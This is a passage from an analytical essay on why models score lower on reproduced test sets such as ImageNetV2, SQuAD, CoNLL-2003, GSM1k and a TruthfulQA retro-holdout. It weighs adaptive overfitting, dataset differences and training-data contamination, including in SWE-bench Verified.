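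The main exceptions were models trained on far more data. A ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it, and a network trained with 300 million Google pictures was 1.1 points above it, losing 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. More data did not always help, since another network trained on the same Google pictures was 0.2 points below the line. Training on as little as 1/32 of the ordinary ImageNet training set left effective robustness unchanged. These results suggest that the kind of extra data matters more than the amount.

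OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the class name that best fits each picture. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven shifted datasets by up to 75%.

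*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models had positive effective robustness across the natural shifts, and that they also beat ordinary models outright on every dataset except ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 is so similar to ImageNet that training on ImageNet still works well for it.

In an experiment that supports this, CLIP's developers kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using ImageNet's training labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets fell slightly, so most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy rose significantly on only one of the seven, ImageNetV2.

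Captions do not seem to have caused CLIP's robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes CLIP-style models trained only on ImageNet pictures with captions. These models followed roughly the same accuracy trend as ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, and were far less robust than CLIP. CLIP's robustness therefore likely comes from its much broader training data.

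Miller and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, which helps separate two causes of the drop. They took networks trained on ImageNet, which has matching classes, and tested them on the old CIFAR-10 pictures and on CIFAR-10.2 without further training. The networks' training did not favour either set. They lay above the usual line but still did worse on the new pictures. After further training on CIFAR-10, similar networks returned to the usual line. Part of the drop therefore comes from training on data like the old test set, and part comes from the new pictures being harder for current networks in general.

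### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The drop persists in current vision models. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give zero-shot results for five models, including two of their own. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) gives results for fixed networks with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, the method CLIP's developers had tried. The table compares the scores with those predicted from the 152-layer ResNet's shift of 0.342, on the assumption that both studies used MatchedFrequency, the usual version of ImageNetV2.

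| Model | Classifier trained on ImageNet | Old accuracy | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Points above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, So400M | No | 83.81 | 77.75 | 6.1 | 74.0 | 3.7 |
| PE-Core, L | No | 83.56 | 77.91 | 5.7 | 73.7 | 4.2 |
| IronViT-Softmax | No | 83.27 | 76.91 | 6.4 | 73.3 | 3.6 |
| IronViT-Hybrid | No | 82.88 | 76.20 | 6.7 | 72.8 | 3.4 |
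| C-RADIOv4 | No | 81.14 | 75.05 | 6.1 | 70.6 | 4.5 |
| PE-Core, G | Yes | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 0.0 |
| Xray | Yes | 89.3 | 81.4 | 7.9 | 81.6 | −0.2 |
| SigLIP 2, g | Yes | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 81.3 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3 | Yes | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 80.3 | 1.1 |

All nine models lose between 5.7 and 7.9 points, compared with about 11 for good networks in 2019. The best scores on the new images have risen by about ten points since then, and several are now close to the 82.9% that PNASNet scored on the old images.

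The four models with classifiers trained on ImageNet fit the 2019 pattern almost exactly. They lose fewer points than PNASNet because they are more accurate, and the same shift lowers accuracy by fewer points at 89% than at 83%. The old straight line in ordinary percentages was fitted only to models with at most 83% accuracy. It predicts a drop of 10.4 points for the larger PE-Core model, so the actual drop of 7.7 would be mistaken for an advance in robustness.

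The probit prediction also extends beyond the range of the original data, so I checked it on an even more accurate model. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) lists Model Soups ViT-G at 90.94% on ImageNet and 84.22% on ImageNetV2. The predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy is 84.0%. A slope of 0.95 would lower the predictions for these highly accurate models by a little over half a point, which would put most of them slightly above the line.

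The zero-shot models, by contrast, have closed part of the gap, as CLIP did. Their shift on the probit scale is between 0.21 and 0.24, about a third smaller than the old 0.34, and chance cannot explain a difference of around four points on 10,000 images. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible for any model to close, because noisy matching made ImageNetV2 less clear than its makers intended.

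Part of the zero-shot models' advantage may come from ImageNet's original labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the smaller SigLIP 2 model gained 3.5 points from corrected labels, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, gained nothing. The original labels therefore lower the scores of models that never learned ImageNet's labelling patterns. If ImageNetV2's labels lower those models' scores less, their drop between the two test sets looks smaller than it should. Testing this would require scores for the same models on corrected labels for both sets.

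Results for general-purpose chat models are much less consistent. Ramachandran and colleagues gave these models several pictures at a time with a list of all the classes. Between the original test set and the reproduction, GPT-4o fell from 77.2% to 71.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 62.9% to 54.5%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 74.8% to 75.8%. These models are now old, and their scores depend partly on how they are prompted. Another model, o4-mini, was more accurate when given fewer pictures at once. Since nearly every other model does worse on the reproduction, Gemini's rise is more likely to reflect such details than real robustness.

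Models of the same kind still rank in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2 as on the old images. The five zero-shot models keep their order, except that the top two, which are only a quarter of a point apart on the old images, swap places. Accuracy on the old images is a less reliable guide when comparing models of different kinds. The smaller PE-Core model, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 83.6% on the old images. By the 2019 pattern, a network trained on those labels would need about 86.7% there to match it on ImageNetV2.

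## Do reproduced tests for language models show the same drop?

Almost every image classifier loses accuracy on ImageNetV2, and its score on the original test largely predicts the size of the drop. Results on text benchmarks vary more. On a faithful copy of a question-answering test, scores fell by only 1.5 points on average. On a new test of recognising names in news reports, the weakest systems lost a fifth of their score and the best lost nothing. Large language models pose a further problem because the web text they learn from may include the test itself.

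### New questions about Wikipedia

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, dates from 2016. Each example has a passage from Wikipedia, a question about it and an answer, which is always a stretch of words from the passage. The usual score, F1, gives credit for partly correct answers. If P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

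F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "full baseball team" and a model gives "baseball team", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. A model's overall score is its average F1 over all questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected a new SQuAD test set from Wikipedia for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using the original program code from SQuAD's creators. They drew 48 articles at random from the creators' own list of 10,000, excluding those already in SQuAD's public data. They used the text from around June 2016 and matched the original paragraph lengths. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote and answered up to five questions per paragraph, with the same instructions, screen layout and time per task as in 2016. At least two other workers also answered each question. The only changes were a different crowd-work platform,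 because the original had closed, and a limit of five paragraphs per worker instead of a whole article.

SQuAD's official test set is secret, so entrants upload their programs to a server. This let the team rerun more than 100 entries with their exact original settings. The table gives F1 scores for five of these entries and for the team's own members, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set. The members' "original" score comes from SQuAD's public development set.

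| Model or reader | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia set | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their old result. The fitted slope is 0.92, so better models lost slightly more, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Slightly less clear questions or answers are a more likely cause than mild adaptive overfitting, because the human readers, whom nobody had selected by their SQuAD scores, also lost 2.7 points, as many as the best model. Better models would lose more in that case because unclear questions or answers lower near-perfect scores the most.

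The drop may be small because much of SQuAD's procedure survived. The articles came from a fixed list, and the code for splitting them into paragraphs still existed, so Miller and colleagues had few choices to make. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, had filtered candidate images with thresholds that nobody can now recover.

The same team also applied the procedure to other kinds of text. Models lost 3.8 points on average on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human readers lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The team deliberately changed the source of the text, so these drops do not show that SQuAD scores are an inaccurate measure of how well models answer questions about Wikipedia.

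The team could not find out what made the Reddit and Amazon questions so hard for models. It sorted questions by answer type, by how much their grammar differed from the passage's, and by the kind of reasoning they needed, then reweighted the models' scores to match the mix of questions in each new set. Answer type and grammar explained a small part of the drops, and the kind of reasoning explained almost none.

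### Names in the news, 24 years later

CoNLL-2003 tests whether a program can find the names in a news report and sort them into people, places, organisations and others. In an example from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, a program should mark "Ekeus" as a person, "U.N." as an organisation and "Baghdad" as a location. The score is again F1, but calculated over whole names instead of words.

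Nearly all the English test articles in CoNLL-2003 are Reuters reports from 5 to 7 December 1996. For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) collected Reuters reports from the same three days of 2020, split them into words with the same program, and matched the total length of the original test set. They labelled the names themselves, with articles from the old test set mixed in as a check. Their labels on the old articles agreed with the original ones at an F1 of 95.5, compared with 94.6 for the best tagger at the time, so they had learned the original conventions well.

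The only remaining difference was the number of names. The old set has about 5,650, compared with 4,000 in the new set, because it contains many tables of sports results, which are full of names. Leaving out the tables did not affect the results.

Liu and Ritter trained 21 models on the original training articles and tested each on both sets. They report changes as a percentage of the old score, so a fall from 92.5 to 87.3 counts as 5.6%. The changes ranged from a loss of 20% to a gain of 1%. The largest losses were mostly in recurrent networks, which read text word by word. Those in this study used word representations learned from text no later than 2014. Five models improved slightly, including the large version of RoBERTa and the largest T5. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and both were first trained on large collections of text that ran up to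 about 2019.

The age of that earlier text explains much of the drop. Liu and Ritter retrained ELMo, a set of word representations, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of 2007 to 2011. Its F1 on the 2020 reports rose from 87.1 to 90.8, and its loss relative to the old test shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. They also trained copies of RoBERTa further, each on news from a single year, and the copies trained on later years tended to do better on the new test (a correlation of 0.55). No one has found a cause of the ImageNetV2 drop that developers could remove so directly.

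Across all the models, each extra point on the old test went with 2.73 extra points on the new one. Liu and Ritter treat this slope as evidence against adaptive overfitting, but the better models had often also learned from newer text, which could hide some overfitting. In their other check, which avoids this problem, they reshuffled the original articles into new training and test sets and retrained 17 of the models. Fifteen did better on the new test articles than on the official ones. They had the resources for only one reshuffle, so the new test articles may have been easier.

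### When the test is in the training data

Adaptive overfitting requires someone to look at test scores and change the model in response. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score even if nobody looks at it. In a minor case on SQuAD, three entries did not follow the usual relationship between scores on the public development set and the secret test set, because their makers had trained them on the development questions.

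Developers of large language models can also train on test questions by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the main ways test questions get into training data. A web crawl may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Practice questions used in later training may include close copies. Some developers may also include test questions on purpose to raise their scores. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

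Test questions often appear in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models, contains 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test. These figures do not show how many points a model gains from this exposure, because a model may encounter a question once among trillions of words and retain nothing useful.

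Fresh questions offer a way to measure the gain, since no model can have seen them. As with images, though, the new questions may also be harder. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes this point about the best-known case, a copy of an arithmetic test. Memorisation would explain a lower score on the copy, but an imperfect match between the two tests would explain it equally well, as would a model having only adapted to the old test's style.

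### A thousand new arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and by mid-2024 the best models were getting more than 95% of them right. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a reproduction of GSM8K built at Scale AI, which paid the writers and checkers about $180,000.

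Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The team requested problems with each number of steps in the same proportions as in GSM8K, and banned writers from using chatbots. Another worker then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a final review cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because language models have more trouble with large numbers, the team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's as closely as possible, which left 1,205 problems.

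The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, as the team acknowledges, so it ran three checks:

- Workers saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time in 1,205 attempts, where guessing gives 20%. The difference is within chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are no harder. With so few people, the check could still miss a difference of 10%.
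- Two models with training data from before GSM8K's release had similar scores on both sets. This tells us little about GPT-2, whose largest version solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones. A model that fails nearly everything would do equally badly on a harder set.

Of the 63 models in the main results, 52 scored lower on GSM1k. Many of these drops are within sampling error, which is about 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy and 2 points for one with 93%. The table gives accuracies in percent for nine models. The last column gives the drop when the team used a prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format.

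| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April version | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
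| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while most in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families did not. A harder test set should lower every model's accuracy, as ImageNetV2 did. Strong models lose fewer points from the same increase in difficulty, but that explains only part of the difference between families. Yi-6B-Chat's accuracy fell by 0.21 on the probit scale. The same shift would lower GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.1% to 89.9%, but it scored 92.9%. Most of the larger drops must therefore come from something specific to those models.

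The size of each drop is less certain than the pattern. With the other prompt, Llama 3's drop almost vanished and Gemini's grew. DeepSeekMath went from apparently gaining 3 points to losing 6, and its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%. The 18.7% was probably so low because the automatic marking rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, found similar sensitivity in a test of how well models track a hidden chess piece. One Gemini model did worse than uniform guessing by 0.053 on the study's error measure, but rebuilding the test software and settings around the same named model on a single day shifted that measure by 0.043. A comparison between old and new questions is therefore reliable only if the same people run both in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues did.

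To test for memorisation, they measured how readily each open model would generate the text of GSM8K's test problems. A language model gives every next piece of text x_i a probability based on the text before it. For a problem with c characters, the measure is

(1/c) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)),

and higher values mean that the text is less surprising to the model. If a model trained on the test problems, its value should be high. Across models, the rank correlation between this value and the drop on GSM1k was 0.36, with a 3% probability of a correlation that strong by chance. The study's abstract calls 0.36 the squared correlation, but the detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which makes the square only about 0.13.

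Memorising the problems therefore explains at most part of the drop. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest value and its Instruct version the highest, yet their drops were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a fairly low value but lost 7.2 points. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this exposed it to GSM8K's lines of reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had high values and almost no drop, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Developers may also have collected practice problems in GSM8K's style, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it, which is ordinary adaptive overfitting.

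The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, not far behind Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

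### Proving that the copy matches

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wanted firmer evidence that a new test set matched the original before comparing scores. They define a retro-holdout as a new test set that could pass for a withheld part of the original. A candidate qualifies only if none of four statistical tests finds a difference at the 5% level.

Haimes and colleagues reproduced part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular but false answers, such as whether tomato juice removes the smell of a skunk. Many of the original candidate questions had been tested on a version of GPT-3 and thrown out if it answered them correctly. No one can repeat that filtering because the model is no longer available. The reproduction therefore covers only unfiltered questions in the category "Misconceptions".

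For each new question, a writer picked an old one at random and imitated its topic, sentence structure and answer choices. The writers used no language models. They also tried to copy the original test's quirks, including its focus on the United States and its occasional mistakes. After each round, the team compared word frequencies and looked for clusters of similar questions, then revised. The table gives the final results of the four tests.

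| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap for three models from before TruthfulQA | −1.3 ± 2.8, −1.2 ± 7.4 and −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| A trained classifier (BERT) tells old from new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the one new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity of meaning between questions, compared with random splits | probability of 6.7% | above 5% |

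Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small sample makes differences harder to detect. Two of the three accuracy gaps have margins of 7 or 8 points, and the classifier cannot rule out a gap of that size either. If a model scores 8 points lower on one set than on the other, the calculation for CIFAR-10.1 guarantees only that a classifier can tell the sets apart 4 points better than guessing, and BERT's 53.7% is close to that. Models from before TruthfulQA are also weak, so they may fail on hard and very hard questions alike. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a young child two mathematics exams that differ only in the parts far above the child's level. They tried to offset the problem by giving the old models worked examples and several guesses.

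All 20 newer models then took both tests, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The likely mismatch in difficulty is too small to explain a gap of 16 points, but it might explain one of 8. An earlier study had measured how often the same three models could fill in a missing wrong answer from TruthfulQA word for word. The rates were 10% for GPT-3.5, 12% for GPT-4 and 15% for Mistral 7B, so the gap was smaller for models with higher rates. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but again memorised text does not predict the size of the gap well.

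One difference from the GSM1k results is that GPT-4 shows a clear gap here but none on arithmetic. This may be because a model that reasons well can solve a new arithmetic problem, whereas answering a question about a misconception mostly depends on having seen the relevant fact.

Haimes and colleagues also applied their tests to 50 published GSM1k problems. BERT distinguished these from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, and the similarity test gave a probability of 3.0%, so GSM1k would not qualify as a retro-holdout. Their own set only just passed the similarity test, at 6.7%, so the difference between the two sets is small. Zhang and colleagues later corrected their published list, which had included some problems from an unfinished version of GSM1k. If Haimes and colleagues used the uncorrected list, the final problems may match GSM8K better than this result suggests.

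### Fresh questions for newer models

Neither copy is a clean test of 2026 models, and each new generation of models will need new questions. Parts of the new TruthfulQA questions have been on the web since January 2024, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release all of GSM1k by June 2025. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly other sites copy a benchmark once it is public, and warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for instance through the outputs of other models.

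Yearly exams provide reproduced tests for language models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for school students has new problems every year from the same organisers, though nobody holds the difficulty constant. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with training data up to July 2024 solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025.

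Most of that gap comes from problems on which the model never finished its reasoning. It finished 62.0% of the old problems and got 90.3% of those right, while it finished 36.7% of the new ones and got all of those right. It also answered 6.6% of the unfinished old problems correctly, probably from memory, but this added only 2.5 points to its old score. The study concludes that the 2025 problems are harder or less familiar, and that memorised answers are not the main cause of the gap. That is plausible, but partly remembering a solution could also help a model finish, so memorisation could explain more of the gap than those 2.5 points. The 36.7% is also uncertain by about 17 points either way because there are only 30 new problems.

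*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did much worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, and the paper attributes this to overfitting. It also describes the 2025 exam as harder, and that difference in difficulty could produce the same drop.

Another approach is to keep part of a benchmark secret from the start. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, published 30 questions and held back 112. The 28 models tested scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the secret ones, the opposite of what contamination would cause. The paper gives an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points, but this accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of models. All the models answered the same 30 public questions, and a different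 30 could easily have moved the average by 8 points. The paper does not present this comparison as a test for contamination, and a few dozen questions are too few for a good one.

### SWE-bench Verified

The clearest recent evidence of contamination comes from inspecting the existing problems in a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, rather than collecting new ones. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. It succeeds if the program then passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI chose the 500 problems from a larger set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate.

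OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests require the repair to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never mentions. In 18.8%, they check for features that the description leaves out. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

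About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Some recent progress toward 84% may therefore have come from passing tests that a good programmer would fail.

GPT-5.2 did pass such tests, solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6 points on the benchmark. For one of them, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description does not mention. The model's written reasoning notes that this setting appeared in a later version of the software. The model may have learned this from the project's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, in which case removing benchmark files from the training data would not have prevented it.

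OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI does not say how many problems this worked for, so the experiment shows that the models had seen parts of the benchmark but not how much this raised their scores.

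OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases using the same questioning. Pro is a separate benchmark, so a lower score there doesn't show how much scores on SWE-bench Verified are inflated. Measuring that would require a new test set, built from new bugs in the same 12 projects and reviewed by the same rules. The new set would probably contain the same kinds of faulty tests, but models could no longer recall the unstated requirements. Their scores would then fall even if they were just as good at repairing software.

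## How much of a model's competence rests on factors that no description records?

A rebuilt SWE-bench Verified would probably lower scores for a reason that someone could find by reading the hidden tests. The image reproductions are more puzzling, because nobody has found the reason. One tempting conclusion is that networks owe part of their accuracy to properties of the test images that no document mentions. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

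1. Recht and colleagues followed the documented steps for collecting the images.
2. Accuracy fell.
3. Chance and tuning to the old test sets do not account for the fall.
4. Accuracy therefore depends on something that the documents leave open.

### How well the premises hold

The drop in accuracy is undisputed, and there is good evidence that chance and tuning explain little of it. Sampling error accounts for about one percentage point, and the experiments on MNIST and on deliberate tuning suggest that adaptive overfitting accounts for less than one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out an inflation that affects every model equally. But even allowing two or three points for sampling error and overfitting together would leave most of the average drop of nearly 12 points on ImageNetV2 unexplained.

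The claim that the team followed the documented steps is weaker, because it deliberately searched for photographs from later years and looked for near-duplicates more thoroughly than the original organisers had. Any drop in accuracy caused by these changes is not evidence of gaps in the documents. CIFAR-10.1 has the further problem that Krizhevsky's students had first pick of Tiny Images. If they took the clearest pictures, a second team would get harder ones even with a complete record of every decision.

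A critic could also reply that a better reproduction would have shown little drop. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* estimates that the average drop would have been about 3.6 points instead of 11.7 if the ImageNetV2 team had matched true selection frequencies. On this view, most of the drop comes from the team's statistical error rather than from gaps in the documents.

As the critic says, the size of a drop partly measures the quality of the copy. The team matched votes because it could not apply the original rule. ImageNet's organisers had never published their agreement thresholds, and even those might have meant little for a different group of workers. No one could have made the better reproduction from the written record alone, because Engstrom and colleagues' correction required the old validation images and 40 new votes on each one they used.

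Differences among the three versions of ImageNetV2 also support this conclusion, independently of the drop. All three fit the published account of how ImageNet chose its pictures, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. Neither tuning nor a change of source can explain that difference, so test sets that fit the published account can vary in accuracy by at least that much. The drop on MatchedFrequency shows only the result of one careful team's choices within that range.

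### Written down, recoverable or lost

The factors that affect a score differ in how a later team can get at them.

| Status | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | Source collection, classes, labelling instructions | Class definitions, format of the workers' task |
| Recoverable only from the original data | Mix of search keywords | Selection frequencies |
| Lost | Which pictures the students rejected, and why | The workers of 2010 to 2012 and their agreement thresholds |

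A factor can move between these rows. Recht and colleagues could recover the keyword mix because every CIFAR-10 picture had an exact copy in Tiny Images. They recorded part of the mix by printing the 25 most common keywords for each class, with their shares. Without that list, the mix would have become much harder to recover when Tiny Images was retracted. The Flickr origin of ImageNet's validation images could also have been lost, since the team learned it in person from one of the organisers.

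Once a factor is lost, more analysis may not recover it. The *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a medical benchmark whose surviving files no longer matched its intended procedure. The audit identified which old calculations could still be reconstructed, but it gave no corrected scores because the remaining evidence did not determine them. Obtaining those scores would require a new study with a procedure fixed in advance.

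Engstrom and colleagues attribute 8.1 points of the drop to selection frequency, though about 2 of those points rest on an extrapolation. The rest belong with the recoverable factors, because anyone who has the old images can show them to enough workers to measure their selection frequencies, then choose new images to match, without knowing the original thresholds. But selection frequency is only a stand-in for whatever makes an image hard, so a team could match it perfectly and still be unable to describe the hard images.

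The remaining 3.6 points do not fit in any one row. A better statistical model of the differences between workers could explain part of them. Another part may come from a change in workers' standards between the two projects, which can no longer be measured. For example, suppose the original workers would have rejected one in ten of the new images, and networks score 30 points lower on those. Including them would lower accuracy on the new set by 3 points. These numbers are made up, but they show that a modest change in standards could account for most of the remainder. Some of it could also come from adaptive overfitting, which is not a property of the images. Given the margin of error of 1.5 points, the remainder could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 points.

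### Why neither figure is a share of competence

An estimate of how much of a model's competence rests on undescribed factors depends as much on the two test sets compared as on the model. PNASNet lost 10.7 of its 82.9 points on MatchedFrequency, which would put the share at 13%. It scored a point higher on TopImages than on the old images, so the same calculation gives minus 1%.

The percentage lost also varies between models tested on the same pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, the best model lost 3% of its original score and the weakest lost 18%, although the undocumented differences between the two test sets were the same for both models. The best model lost less mainly because it started at a higher accuracy.

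The share of the drop assigned to each cause can also depend on which cause is corrected first. The 8.1 and 3.6 points sum to 11.7 because Engstrom and colleagues defined the second figure as the remainder after the first. If they had first corrected for images with several valid labels, that correction might have accounted for some of the same points. Larson and Leach met this problem in RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned documents. Correcting its labels raises the measured accuracy and removing its duplicates lowers it, but these effects are not additive. Adjusting a published score for each fault in turn therefore does not correct it, and Larson and Leach instead measured accuracy with all of the faults repaired at once.

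An average score also doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, rebuilt a published system that finds defects, such as blur and pen marks, in scanned slides of human tissue. Two versions had almost the same overall F1, 67.3 and 67.6. The second found more of the pen-marked area than the first (61% compared with 49%) but less of the blurred area (85% compared with 89%). Blur made up more than half of the area labelled as defective, so a small loss there offset a large gain elsewhere. The overall score would not help a laboratory with many pen-marked slides choose between the two versions.

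The answer also depends on whether competence means doing better than another network or being right 83% of the time on new Flickr photographs. Undescribed factors matter a great deal for accuracy but hardly affect comparisons between models, which keep nearly the same ranking on every version of ImageNetV2.

Shankar and colleagues' trained labellers lost only about half a point on the new images, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points under the same scoring. The undescribed factors therefore matter much more for networks than for careful people. We learn something about the networks from this difference, whereas a drop in their scores alone could simply reflect harder questions, as on any school exam.

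### Models that tie on the test set and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Training then picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave differently on other data.

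This differs from the more familiar explanation for failures in practice, that the training data contain a misleading clue. Some skin-cancer images, for instance, show a surgeon's ink marks around the suspicious spot, and a network can learn to look for ink. If that were the whole problem, every network trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million Google pictures, and ran its final training on ImageNet 30 times.

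They then tested the networks on artificially degraded ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent ± the standard deviation between copies of the same network.

| Test | ResNet, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
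| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

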